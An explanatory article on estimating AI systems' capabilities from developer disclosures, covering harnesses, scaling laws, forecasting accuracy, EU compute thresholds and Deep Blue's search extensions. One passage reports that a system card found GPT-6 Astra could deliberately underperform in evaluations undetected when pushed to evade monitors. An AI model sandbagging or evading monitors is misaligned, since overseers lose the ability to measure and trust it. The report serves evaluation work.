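# Estimating an AI system's capability from published descriptions when its inference procedure is secret

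## What developers publish about an AI system and what they leave out

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems, tried OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra on unfamiliar puzzle games, running it with two different pieces of surrounding software. The model's best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Capability estimation from published descriptions means judging how well an AI system can perform from what its developer has released about it. Regulators, customers, rival developers and safety researchers may all make such estimates, often with no access to the system or with access only on the developer's terms. Developers usually publish test scores and some information about how they built the system. They publish much less about its inference procedure, which is how it gets from a question to an answer.

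### The four parts of a system

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Training determines the values of the numbers inside the function, called parameters, and the model's size is how many it has. The parameters are arranged in layers, and the architecture is the kinds of layers, their number and width, and how they connect. Training compute is the total arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

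The inference procedure is everything the system does between receiving a question and giving its answer. In the simplest procedure, the model writes the answer directly. Most current systems first write a long stretch of reasoning, which the user may never see, and some produce several answers and choose among them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that passes the user's text through a hidden procedure, possibly with several language models and further processing before and after them, and returns text. An outsider therefore cannot assume that a single model wrote the answer.

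The computing budget limits how much computation the procedure can use to answer. Researchers call this computation test-time compute, to distinguish it from training compute, and for language models they often measure it in tokens. The same procedure can have different budgets. For example, "reason first, then answer" can run for eight thousand tokens or for several hundred thousand.

The last item is the harness, also called a scaffold, which is the software around the model that sets its tools, its memory between steps and what it is shown. On a long task, the working history can exceed the text the model can take in at once. The harness then has to drop some of the history or replace the earlier part with a shorter summary or stored state, which engineers call compaction. ARC Prize's two scores came from two ways of handling that history. There is no sharp line between the harness and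 the inference procedure, because choosing the best of ten answers can happen out of sight on the developer's servers or in a customer's own program.

In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call improvements that do not come from the base model "non-model gains". They distinguish gains from more computation at answering time; gains from tools, scaffolds and narrow extra training; and gains from restricted assets, such as classified data, that the developer never had. One example is Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and which they describe as the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Their second category spans more than one of the four parts, because narrow extra training changes the parameters and so,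 strictly, produces a new model. They acknowledge that the base model still matters a great deal, and argue only that its share of the total gain may shrink.

### Why a description yields a range

The score S that a system gets on a task can be written as

S = f(M, P, B, H, T),

where M is the model, P the inference procedure, B the budget, H the harness and T the task. A published description fixes some of these and leaves the others open. Suppose that a reader knows the model and the task exactly and nothing else. The reader then has no single number to calculate, only a set of scores, one for each combination of procedure, budget and harness that fits the description. The honest estimate runs from the lowest of these to the highest. Each further detail that the developer publishes rules out some combinations, and the range can only narrow or stay as it was.

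The width of the range depends heavily on the task. *DeepSeek-V4*, a 2026 report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives scores for one set of parameters, those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in three modes. On problems from the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, the model scored 31.7% without written reasoning, 94.0% in its "High" reasoning mode and 95.2% in "Max". On MMLU-Pro, an exam of academic knowledge, it scored 82.9%, 87.1% and 87.5% in the same modes. Someone who had every parameter but did not know the mode would face an uncertainty of more than 60 points on the mathematics problems and less than five on the exam. The modes differed in both procedure and token limit, which was 8,000 without reasoning, 128,000 in High and 384,000 in Max, so readers cannot tell from the scores how much each contributed.

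A single test result still gives firm information, of a one-sided kind. Let R stand for the resources that someone can spend on getting the best out of a model, and define its capability on task T as

C(M, T, R) = the maximum of f(M, P, B, H, T) over every P, B and H that R can pay for.

C is the highest score that any set-up within resources R can produce, so the score from any one of them is a lower bound on C. Elicitation tries to close the gap by getting the model to perform as well as it can with given resources. Specifying R matters because a model's absolute ceiling is increasingly hard to find, according to Goemans and colleagues. The search takes ever more computation and experiments with scaffolds, and they observe that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get from a model in a given time.

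OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a small test in a footnote. The test measured how often a model could turn 20 recent vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI's older model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% at similar settings "when hitting fewer limits". The lower score was therefore a valid lower bound on the model's capability but a poor estimate of it. With only 20 vulnerabilities, the scores amount to roughly one and two successes, so the exact size of the improvement is unreliable.

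The bound applies to the best available set-up, and other set-ups may do worse. DeepSeek reported 95.2%, but a customer who switched the reasoning off would get about a third of that. OpenAI's launch table likewise gives the maximum score at any level of reasoning effort, and the company warns that production ChatGPT may give slightly different output from the research environment and API in which it ran the tests.

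The bound can fail if contamination or cheating raises the score above the ability that the test was meant to measure. Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in the training data, so the model recalls what it should have worked out. Cheating means that the system reaches a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend, such as by finding the answer key. OpenAI built its set of recent vulnerabilities partly out of concern that exposure to old ones may have affected results on the existing test, ExploitBench. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 39.0% on the recent set, so a perfect score on old vulnerabilities does not guarantee a similar score on new ones. The drop is not a measure of contamination, because the new problems may be harder, and OpenAI notes that some may be impossible to exploit under the test's constraints.

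Luck can also push a measured score above the true rate, so the lower bound needs a statistical margin when the test is short. Deliberate underperformance lowers the score instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released at launch, reports that Astra could hold back in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. A score from such a run would still be a lower bound, but a less useful one.

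### A closed and an open-weight model compared

GPT-6 Astra is a closed model, which customers can use only through OpenAI's products and those of its cloud partners. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run them. Three public documents describe Astra: the launch post, the system card and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form the company completed for the European Union's AI Act. One long technical report describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

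| Item | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | No figure | 1.6 trillion, of which 49 billion work on any one token |
| Architecture | No layer count or width | 61 layers, width 7,168, with the attention design set out in equations |
| Amount of training text | "More than 10 trillion tokens" | 33 trillion tokens |
| Origin of the data | One named web archive, types of source, crawling dates, named models that wrote synthetic text | Broad categories such as web pages, code and scientific papers |
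| Training compute | Number of chips, without duration | No total, but size and token count allow an estimate |
| Reasoning | Training method in general terms; effort levels by name | Three modes with token limits; the extra instruction for "Max" in full |
| Harness in tests | Varies by test, with some settings in footnotes | For coding: a command line and a file editor, 500 steps, 512,000 tokens |

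The disclosures about the model itself differ almost completely. The system card's section on data and training consists of three general paragraphs, and neither it nor the other two documents give the model's size, architecture or compute. Developers of open-weight models commonly disclose size, as DeepSeek does. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another open model family, lists total and active parameters for five rival open-weight models, with totals ranging from 320 billion for GLM-5.3-Flash to 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Total and active counts differ because these models divide many of their parameters into "experts" and send each token through only a few of them.

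OpenAI discloses more about the origin of its closed model's training data than DeepSeek does about its own. OpenAI names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, dates its own crawling from about March 2013 to May 2026, and lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that wrote synthetic training text. DeepSeek names no sources in its account of how it assembled its training text. DeepSeek is more specific about quantity, giving a figure of 33 trillion tokens. OpenAI's answer is "More than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three options on a form, which would also cover DeepSeek's figure or ten times that amount.

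The amount of compute used in training is unclear for both GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said that it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, at its Stargate site in Texas. Converting that into a number of operations requires knowing how long the run lasted, which chips it used and how busy they were. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per training token gives about 10^25 FLOP, excluding the later stages of training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scored 14 companies on what they disclose, found that only IBM and Writer had published the compute of their final training run. DeepSeek came third on compute with 44% of the available points.

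Neither developer describes its inference procedure completely, but the omissions limit outsiders less with DeepSeek's model than with Astra. Anyone who has DeepSeek's parameters can run the model with any procedure, budget and harness, and can find a missing number by experiment. With Astra, an outsider can choose an effort level, count the billed tokens and record the answers, but cannot see the reasoning. Even ARC Prize could not see it. Its better-scoring harness carried Astra's reasoning from one request to the next in a form that the testers could not read.

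Neither the launch post nor the system card's training section gives a reason for leaving out Astra's size and architecture, though OpenAI has explained earlier omissions. The GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) cited competition and the safety implications of large models as reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware, training compute and data construction. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users, citing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable. Competition was cited both times and is the reason most relevant to estimation, because a detail worth hiding from rivals is likely to affect performance.

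### Three kinds of gap

Missing information about inference takes three forms, and they call for different treatment.

Sometimes the developer does not describe the procedure at all. OpenAI offers some subscribers a product called GPT-6 Astra Pro, but its launch post does not explain how Pro differs from Astra. Pro could use longer reasoning, several attempts in parallel or a different model. An estimate has to allow for each of these, and may rest on little more than how much similar products improved on their standard versions in the past.

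In other cases the developer describes the procedure without quantities. DeepSeek says it trained its reasoning modes with different penalties on long answers, but its account of the modes does not give the values. It also describes the pipeline behind its strongest result in formal mathematics, 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam competition. The system writes candidate solutions in ordinary language, filters them by checking its own work, and passes the remaining ones as guidance to an agent that writes machine-checkable proofs. The description does not include how many candidates the system wrote or how many tokens it used. With this much information, an outsider knows which quantities to vary and can work out the score, or the cost, for a small budget and a large one.

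Finally, the system may have changed since the description appeared. The DeepSeek-V4 report covers preview versions, the smaller of which, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. By November 2026, *K2-Horizon* was listing a DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with 552 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. Closed systems can change with less notice. OpenAI warns in the system card that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it scored at launch. The harness can also change. At launch, OpenAI offered an experimental way for Astra to keep searchable notes in Codex, its programming tool, and said that this would become the default within weeks. By 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a technology blog, the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Even an accurate description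 can lead to a wrong estimate if the reader applies it to a later version, so the first check is whether the description, the score and the system in use have the same version and date.

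## Predicting scores from size, architecture and training compute

A reader who knows a model's size and how much text it was trained on can predict its test scores without running it. The usual method is to estimate training compute from those two numbers, then general ability from training compute, and then the score on a particular test from general ability. Researchers derive each step from patterns in earlier models, so the prediction's accuracy depends on how closely the new model resembles them.

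### From parameters to a score

Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute in FLOP. For a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models,

C ≈ 6ND.

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations as the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. In a model that divides its parameters into experts, N counts only the active ones. Architecture enters the calculation almost nowhere else, and the number of layers and their width do not appear in it.

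The next quantity is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the scale of training, and Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form as

L(N, D) = a/N^α + b/D^β + e.

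The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the training text grows. The last term, e, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Developers find the constants by training models of different sizes and fitting the formula to the results. The exponents set how fast the returns diminish. If β were 0.3, for example, ten times as much text would halve the second term and leave the other two unchanged.

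Two models with equal compute can therefore have different losses. For a given C, the loss is lowest when α·a/N^α equals β·b/D^β. Many developers deliberately depart from that balance because a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, correct for this before they compare models. They calculate each model's loss from N and D, find the least compute that could have reached the same loss, and use that figure instead of the model's actual training compute.

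A loss is still not a test score. In a simplified version of the model that Ruan and colleagues tested, general ability G rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and a sigmoid curve converts G into the score p:

G = θ·log C + ν

p = σ(w·G + k), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid is S-shaped, so the score rises slowly at first, fastest around the middle and slowly again near the top. The constants w and k are specific to the test, while θ and ν are specific to the model family, a set of models that one developer trains in a similar way at several sizes. A family with better data or methods gets more ability from the same compute. An outsider who knows N and D but has no test results for the family has to use values of θ and ν from other developers' models.

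### A worked example

Suppose a developer discloses that a model has 70 billion parameters but is vague about how much text it was trained on. A reader estimates 2.4 trillion tokens and thinks the figure could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The central estimate of training compute is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2.4 × 10^12), or about 10^24 FLOP, and the range runs from about 3.4 × 10^23 to 3.0 × 10^24. If the developer also withheld the model's size, the reader would have to estimate it from the model's answers, speed or price, and the range would be wider.

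*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fits a sigmoid that relates pre-training compute directly to the scores of finished models, without first predicting loss. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The compute figure covers only this stage, but the scores also reflect post-training, which includes all later changes to the parameters, such as teaching the model to follow instructions. The curve gives the "attainable" score, which 98% of models with the same pre-training compute do not exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, it is 53.9% on MATH Lvl 5, a set of hard competition problems, and 56.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge.

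The range in compute is easiest to convert into a range of scores using log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because under the sigmoid they rise linearly with log C. A mathematics score of 53.9% has log-odds of 0.16. If, for illustration, the log-odds rise by 1 for every tenfold increase in compute, a factor of three in either direction shifts them by 0.48. The log-odds then run from −0.32 to 0.63, and the score from 42% to 65%. With twice the slope, the score would run from 31% to 75%. With these slopes, not knowing the amount of training text leaves a range of at least 23 points. These estimates are also for a model near the top of its class, and most models with the same compute score lower.

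The release date can matter even more. Zhang and colleagues fitted a second curve, which predicts the attainable score from a model's size and release date instead of its compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable mathematics score rose from 3% at the earliest date in their data to 94% at the latest. A model of that size trained on 13 trillion tokens would have used about 10^24 FLOP, and the first curve gives an attainable score of only 54% for that much compute. The comparison is rough because the two curves use different data, but they nearly agree on MMLU-Pro, at 56% and 52%. Training compute seems to predict scores on a knowledge exam much better than scores on competition mathematics.

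All these figures also depend on using the evaluation pipeline of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues followed this pipeline in their tests. On another set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score varied by more than 60 points depending on the reasoning mode, which is more than the width of any range calculated here.

### How well the predictions have held up

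Zhang and colleagues had scores for about 5,000 existing models on six tests and ran about 2,400 more models themselves. To see whether compute alone predicts attainable scores, they fitted a curve of score against compute to the models of one period, aiming for 98% of models to fall below it, and checked what share of the next period's models did. On four tests, the share was within two percentage points of 98%. Across all six, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

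These errors are in the share of models below the curve, not in test scores. Only 2% of models should exceed the curve, so an error of two points could mean that twice as many did. The curve has a modest advantage over the flat line. It failed mainly in mathematics, where newer models kept exceeding it, chiefly at the high end of compute. On the other tests, the curve from the old leaderboard remained an upper limit for nearly all of the additional models, the latest from March 2026. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of recipe could raise scores at the same compute, and that the curve would then need refitting.

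Measured scores are a better guide than compute, as Ruan and colleagues showed in 2024 with 77 open models from 21 families, none of them instruction-trained. They collected each model's results on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and applied principal component analysis, which finds a few quantities that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers. One quantity accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three for about 97%. Within a family, the main quantity rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

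Ruan and colleagues then fitted their formula to the 47 models with the least training compute, up to the 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP of Meta's Llama-2-7B, and predicted the results of the other 30 on harder tasks. These included arithmetic and word puzzles on which earlier researchers had seen ability appear suddenly as models grew. Predictions from measured ability were much closer than predictions from training compute, which did badly because model families differ so much in how much ability they gain from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues had also published their formulas in May 2024, and that September the formulas extrapolated well to 20 newer models, some of which had not existed in May.

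The same approach used the results of weaker models to predict how GPT-4 would do on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model acts over many steps. The method did not need GPT-4's undisclosed training compute, but it did need the model's scores on ordinary tests, so somebody had to run it first. The method therefore extends published scores to new tasks, which is often the more realistic problem for closed systems. It also helps when the inference procedure is secret, because scores from the finished system already include the procedure's effect. The prediction can still fail if the procedure helps more on the new tasks than on the old ones.

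Pimpale and colleagues wanted to forecast the scores of models that did not yet exist. They compared six forecasting methods, using 38 models and six tests. Each method started from either training compute or release date. Some predicted the test score directly, and others first predicted a measure of general ability, either the main component that Ruan and colleagues had found or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better. The difference between two models' Elo ratings gives the expected result of a comparison between them. Pimpale and colleagues repeatedly fitted each method to older models and tested it on newer ones, counting only the best models of their time. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight, in percentage points.

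| Route to the test score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through main component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best approaches started from the release date. The date is a proxy for both growing compute and improving methods, though it has no effect on a model by itself. A compute figure doesn't capture the improvement in methods. The error estimates are uncertain because few models count as the best of their time and some test periods lasted only two months.

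For their forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date to predict Elo rating, and Elo rating to predict benchmark scores, because developers no longer disclosed training compute for most leading models. They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The low forecast used results from 17 models run in one simple harness, with two command shells, a file editor, and limits of 50 messages and two million tokens. The high forecast added the best publicly reported results from any harness. For January 2026, they predicted 54% (low) and 87% (high) on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and 55% (low) and 66% (high) on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

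The 33-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is several times the method's error in backtesting. It matches what the researchers saw with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved about 33% of the problems in their simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues attribute the smaller gap on Cybench to people having put far less effort into getting good results on that test, so it does not show that harnesses matter less for cybersecurity. They expected the best models to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 with high elicitation and in January 2028 with low. They said these forecasts might be too cautious because they leave out the growing use of computation at answering time.

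January 2026 has passed, so the forecasts can now be checked, but each must be compared with scores from a similar harness. A developer's launch score comes from a harness tuned for the test, so it is evidence about the 87% forecast but cannot refute the 54% one. To test the 54% forecast, someone would have to run models from that date in a harness as plain as the original.

### Predicting from a written description

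The methods so far reduce a model to a few numbers, but other researchers have tried to use more of what a paper or a product page contains. Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues made an early attempt in *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2020). They used hand-chosen features, such as the size of the training set, the average sentence length and the grammatical distance between two languages. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard statistical model, on past results for nine tasks, including translation and grammatical analysis, and used it to predict results that they had held back.

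The method's typical error was 6.0 points when predicting BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one, for TED talk transcripts translated into English. Guessing the average every time gave an error of 12.6, and ten translation researchers who saw the same data had an error of 7.3. The method was less reliable outside the range of its past results. In tests that varied the amount of training text for one language pair at a time, the error was 1.8 points for Turkish to English but 10.0 for Portuguese to English, because few past experiments had scored as high as the Portuguese ones.

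The features described languages and data in detail but combined a model's architecture and training procedure into a single label. The predictor could learn that system A usually beat system B, but it could not have predicted the scores of a new system C from a description. It needed at least a few of C's results first.

Language models can now predict scores from a written description. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, collected 2,290 published results from 1,519 papers. For each, they wrote a description of the task, data and testing method, leaving out the test's name and all scores. They then asked several language models to predict the result on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, with an average error of 14.8 points on results from 2025, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the average. Seven doctoral students had an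 average error of 19.6 on a sample of the same problems, where always guessing the average gave an error of 21.7.

GPT-5 may have already been trained on the papers whose results it was predicting. When it could search the web, about 70% of the source papers became identifiable, so Park and colleagues replaced the search engine with one that excluded those papers. They also tested GPT-5 on 79 results from papers that search engines had not yet indexed. Its average error was 15.0 points without search and 14.1 with it, about the same as on the earlier results. This suggests that memory of the published results was not the main source of its accuracy, although Park and colleagues do not rule out indirect leaks.

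An error of 15 points is too large for most decisions that depend on an exact score. GPT-5 was more useful for ranking, such as predicting which of two parts of the same test would be harder. Its worst mistakes often came from predicting scores too close to what random guessing would give, or from underestimating how errors build up over several steps of reasoning.

The more serious limit for estimating an undisclosed system is that every result in the collection comes from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, two models that people had tested and written about at length. Park and colleagues held the model nearly constant and varied the task, whereas someone reading the announcement of a new closed system is familiar with the tests but not the model. The 15-point error does not carry over to that case. I would be surprised if the error were smaller there, since the description would also leave out the inference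 procedure.

### Why equal compute gives unequal scores

The rule C ≈ 6ND covers pre-training compute, but post-training can change scores a great deal while adding little compute. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after post-training. On MMLU-Pro, the models without post-training were already close to the attainable score for their compute, but on mathematics and instruction following they were well below it. Pre-training compute alone therefore predicts knowledge better than reasoning.

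Post-training can also use a lot of compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its model Grok 4 as on pre-training. The rule would then leave out about half of the total. Adding that half might not correct the prediction, because a FLOP of reinforcement learning may not improve performance by the same amount as a FLOP of pre-training. Ord's impression is that the roughly 10^26 FLOP of post-training did not significantly improve Grok 4's performance.

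Methods also improve, so a given score takes fewer parameters each year. Researchers call this trend the "Densing Law", after the rising density of ability per parameter. The rise from 3% to 94% in mathematics at a constant 13 billion parameters is an extreme example, and the rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro over the same period is a milder one. Part of the trend comes from training smaller models for longer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares the size of published models with the size that a scaling law recommends for their compute, and finds that the ratio of actual to recommended size fell by about 42% a year. An old relation between size and score will therefore underestimate new models.

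Training compute matters more than size for predicting scores, but even at the frontier, more compute does not always mean a better model. OpenAI did not disclose the training compute for GPT-5 or its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPT-5 probably used less. If that is right, ranking the two models by training compute would wrongly place GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

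### Training compute as a legal threshold

Some governments have used training compute to decide which models need closer attention. Under the European Union's AI Act, general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP count as posing "systemic risk", and their providers have extra duties. President Biden's executive order on AI, no longer in force, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. California's AI safety law combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold.

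Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, and that its fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for many high-risk systems but kept those for general-purpose models, including the systemic-risk duties, on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

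Applying the threshold takes the same arithmetic as the worked example, and uncertainty matters most for estimates close to the threshold. The estimate of about 10^25 FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 9.7 × 10^24 before rounding, which is just under the threshold, so a modest amount of later training would take the model over it. Outsiders cannot do the calculation for GPT-6 Astra, though a regulator could ask for the figures.

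Ord argues that test-time compute weakens training-compute thresholds, because a developer or user can raise a model's performance after training has ended. He cites an estimate that using ten times as much compute to answer a question can improve performance as much as using three to ten times as much in pre-training. If that rate held for a second tenfold increase, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with a hundred times the usual compute would perform like one trained with between 9 × 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. Most of that range is above the European threshold of 10^25, although the model's own training compute is only a tenth of the threshold. Ord adds that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. The cost of so much compute also limits how widely a model could be used this way, but it would matter less to someone who needed only a few answers, for example about chemical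 or biological weapons.

*The Inference Gap*, an ICML poster by Caparelli Piochi, cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, roughly a third of the European threshold. This shows that a model below the threshold can match a leading model of its time. It is weaker evidence about test-time compute, because DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to teach R1 to reason, and more thinking time alone would not have turned the underlying model into R1.

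Ruiloba Portilla defends the thresholds with data on published models, grouped by training compute and by the number of tokens they used to answer. He found that the groups with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either way, models with a tenth of the training compute needed more than ten times as many tokens to reach the same score, and beyond some point extra tokens stop helping. On this view, a model far below the threshold cannot catch up just by using more tokens.

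Ruiloba Portilla's comparison groups models of different dates, and he finds that newer models score higher for the same number of tokens. Some of the apparent benefit of training compute may therefore come from newer methods. Comparing gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b avoids that problem, because OpenAI released both on the same day. The larger model had nine times the training compute and scored higher at every budget. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of using tools in conversation. The analysis is one researcher's own, done during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which proposes an international ban on training above 10^24 FLOP.

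I find the defence of compute thresholds convincing when their purpose is to pick out models for closer examination. That needs only a rough ordering, and training compute still gives one among models of similar date. But a model below the threshold isn't necessarily safe to ignore, and a threshold set one year may not suit the next. As methods improve, models below a fixed threshold become more capable, and as budgets grow, more models exceed it.

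The European threshold still does not account for either change. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls from experts and governments. The Commission can change the figure by itself through a delegated act, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. A higher threshold would free some large but unremarkable models from the extra duties, but it would also let more models like DeepSeek-R1 stay below it. Caparelli Piochi proposes adding inference rules that would require developers to declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set and to test for dangerous capabilities at that budget.

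## Deep Blue and the value of undisclosed search extensions

Chess programs had something like a reasoning budget long before language models did, namely the number of positions they could examine before each move. When IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, its budget was well publicised, but little was known about how it searched. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the match, outsiders knew beforehand only that IBM had remade the machine's chess chip and that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin was working full-time on its chess knowledge. IBM also gave a speed of roughly 200 million positions per second. Deep Blue's designers later published much of the missing information, so readers can check an outside estimate against the designers' figures.

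### How a chess program searches

A chess program tries each legal move in the current position, then each reply, then each answer to the reply, and so on. The resulting positions form a game tree. The program stops after a set number of plies (moves by one player), and an evaluation function estimates how many pawns ahead the program is in each final position, or leaf. The program then works backwards from the leaves, taking the highest value where it is to move and the lowest where its opponent is to move. This rule is called minimax. A search that covers every legal move to the same depth is called a full-width or brute-force search.

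If each position has b legal moves, a full-width search to depth d reaches b^d leaves. Chess positions have about 35 legal moves on average, so a 12-ply search would reach about 3.4 × 10^18 leaves, far too many for any machine.

Alpha-beta search finds the same move with much less work. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, and the first opposing reply it tries against a second move wins the program's queen. It can skip the other replies, because the second move is already worse than the first. The program saves nothing if it tries the worst moves first, and saves the most if it always tries the best move first. In that best case, it examines every move at one level of the tree but only one at the next, and the number of leaves falls to about b^(d/2), which is about 1.8 billion for 12 plies.

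A search that stops at a fixed depth makes errors when it stops in the middle of an exchange. A line that ends just after White takes a knight looks good for White, even if Black is about to take back. Programs therefore add a quiescence search, which continues from each leaf through captures, and sometimes checks, until the position is calm. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chip, cites an early measurement in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999) in which quiescence search was worth as much as four extra plies. Quiescence search usually multiplies the number of positions by only two to four, whereas four more plies can multiply it by a thousand.

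### Searching forced lines more deeply

A search extension makes the program look further along selected lines. Strong players do this when the replies are forced, because a line with one sensible move at each turn is easy to follow a long way. Some extension rules use chess knowledge, such as "search one ply deeper after a check". Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) introduced the singular extension, a rule that needed no chess knowledge.

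A singular move is one that is much better than every alternative. To find one, the program first searches a position normally and notes the value of the best move. It then searches the other moves again, usually to a reduced depth, to check whether any comes within a set margin of that value. If none does, the best move is singular, and the program searches it again more deeply. For example, when White takes a knight and Black can recapture, every other move may leave Black three pawns worse off. With a margin of one pawn, the recapture is singular. The second search of the alternatives takes extra computation even when the program finds no singular move.

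Deep Blue used a more elaborate scheme called "dual credit with delayed extensions" (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, *Deep Blue*, 2001). A forced or forcing move earns its side credit in steps of a quarter of a ply, and the program extends the line only when one side has accumulated enough. This keeps the search from growing without end, as it would if the program extended every forced exchange in full. If a side's credit c reaches the limit of 2, the program adds c − 2 plies, rounded up to a whole number, and deducts the same amount from both sides' credit, though never below zero.

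Suppose, for illustration, that each forced reply by Black earns 0.75 credits. After two such replies Black has 1.5, and the search is not extended. The third brings the total to 2.25, so the program searches one ply deeper and Black's credit drops to 1.25. A long series of forced moves therefore keeps extending the search, though a single one does not. Each side has its own account because both may be under pressure on the line of best play, and a shared account would fill too quickly.

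Singular moves earned credit, and moves with only one or two good alternatives earned less. A reply that was the only legal move could earn a full two plies. The program also gave credit for answering a threat, which it detected by letting one side pass and checking whether that side quickly lost something. It gave further credit for moves that an earlier move had made possible, and for traditional cases such as advancing a pawn with a clear path to promotion.

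### What the team published, and when

The designers published two articles on the earlier technology in 1990. *Singular Extensions* (Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu, 1990) described the original rule for specialists. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) described Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, for readers of *Scientific American*. Both came out before the team rewrote its search software for the next machine, Deep Thought 2, where the credit scheme began.

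Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995), in *Deep Blue System Overview*, mentioned a revised and more selective version of singular extensions but did not explain it. They did report that with it, a 12-ply brute-force search typically reached about 36 plies at its deepest. They also planned a machine with 1,024 chips and an effective speed of about a billion positions per second. The machine that played Kasparov in 1997 had 480 chips and was much slower, so the overview's hardware description was out of date by then.

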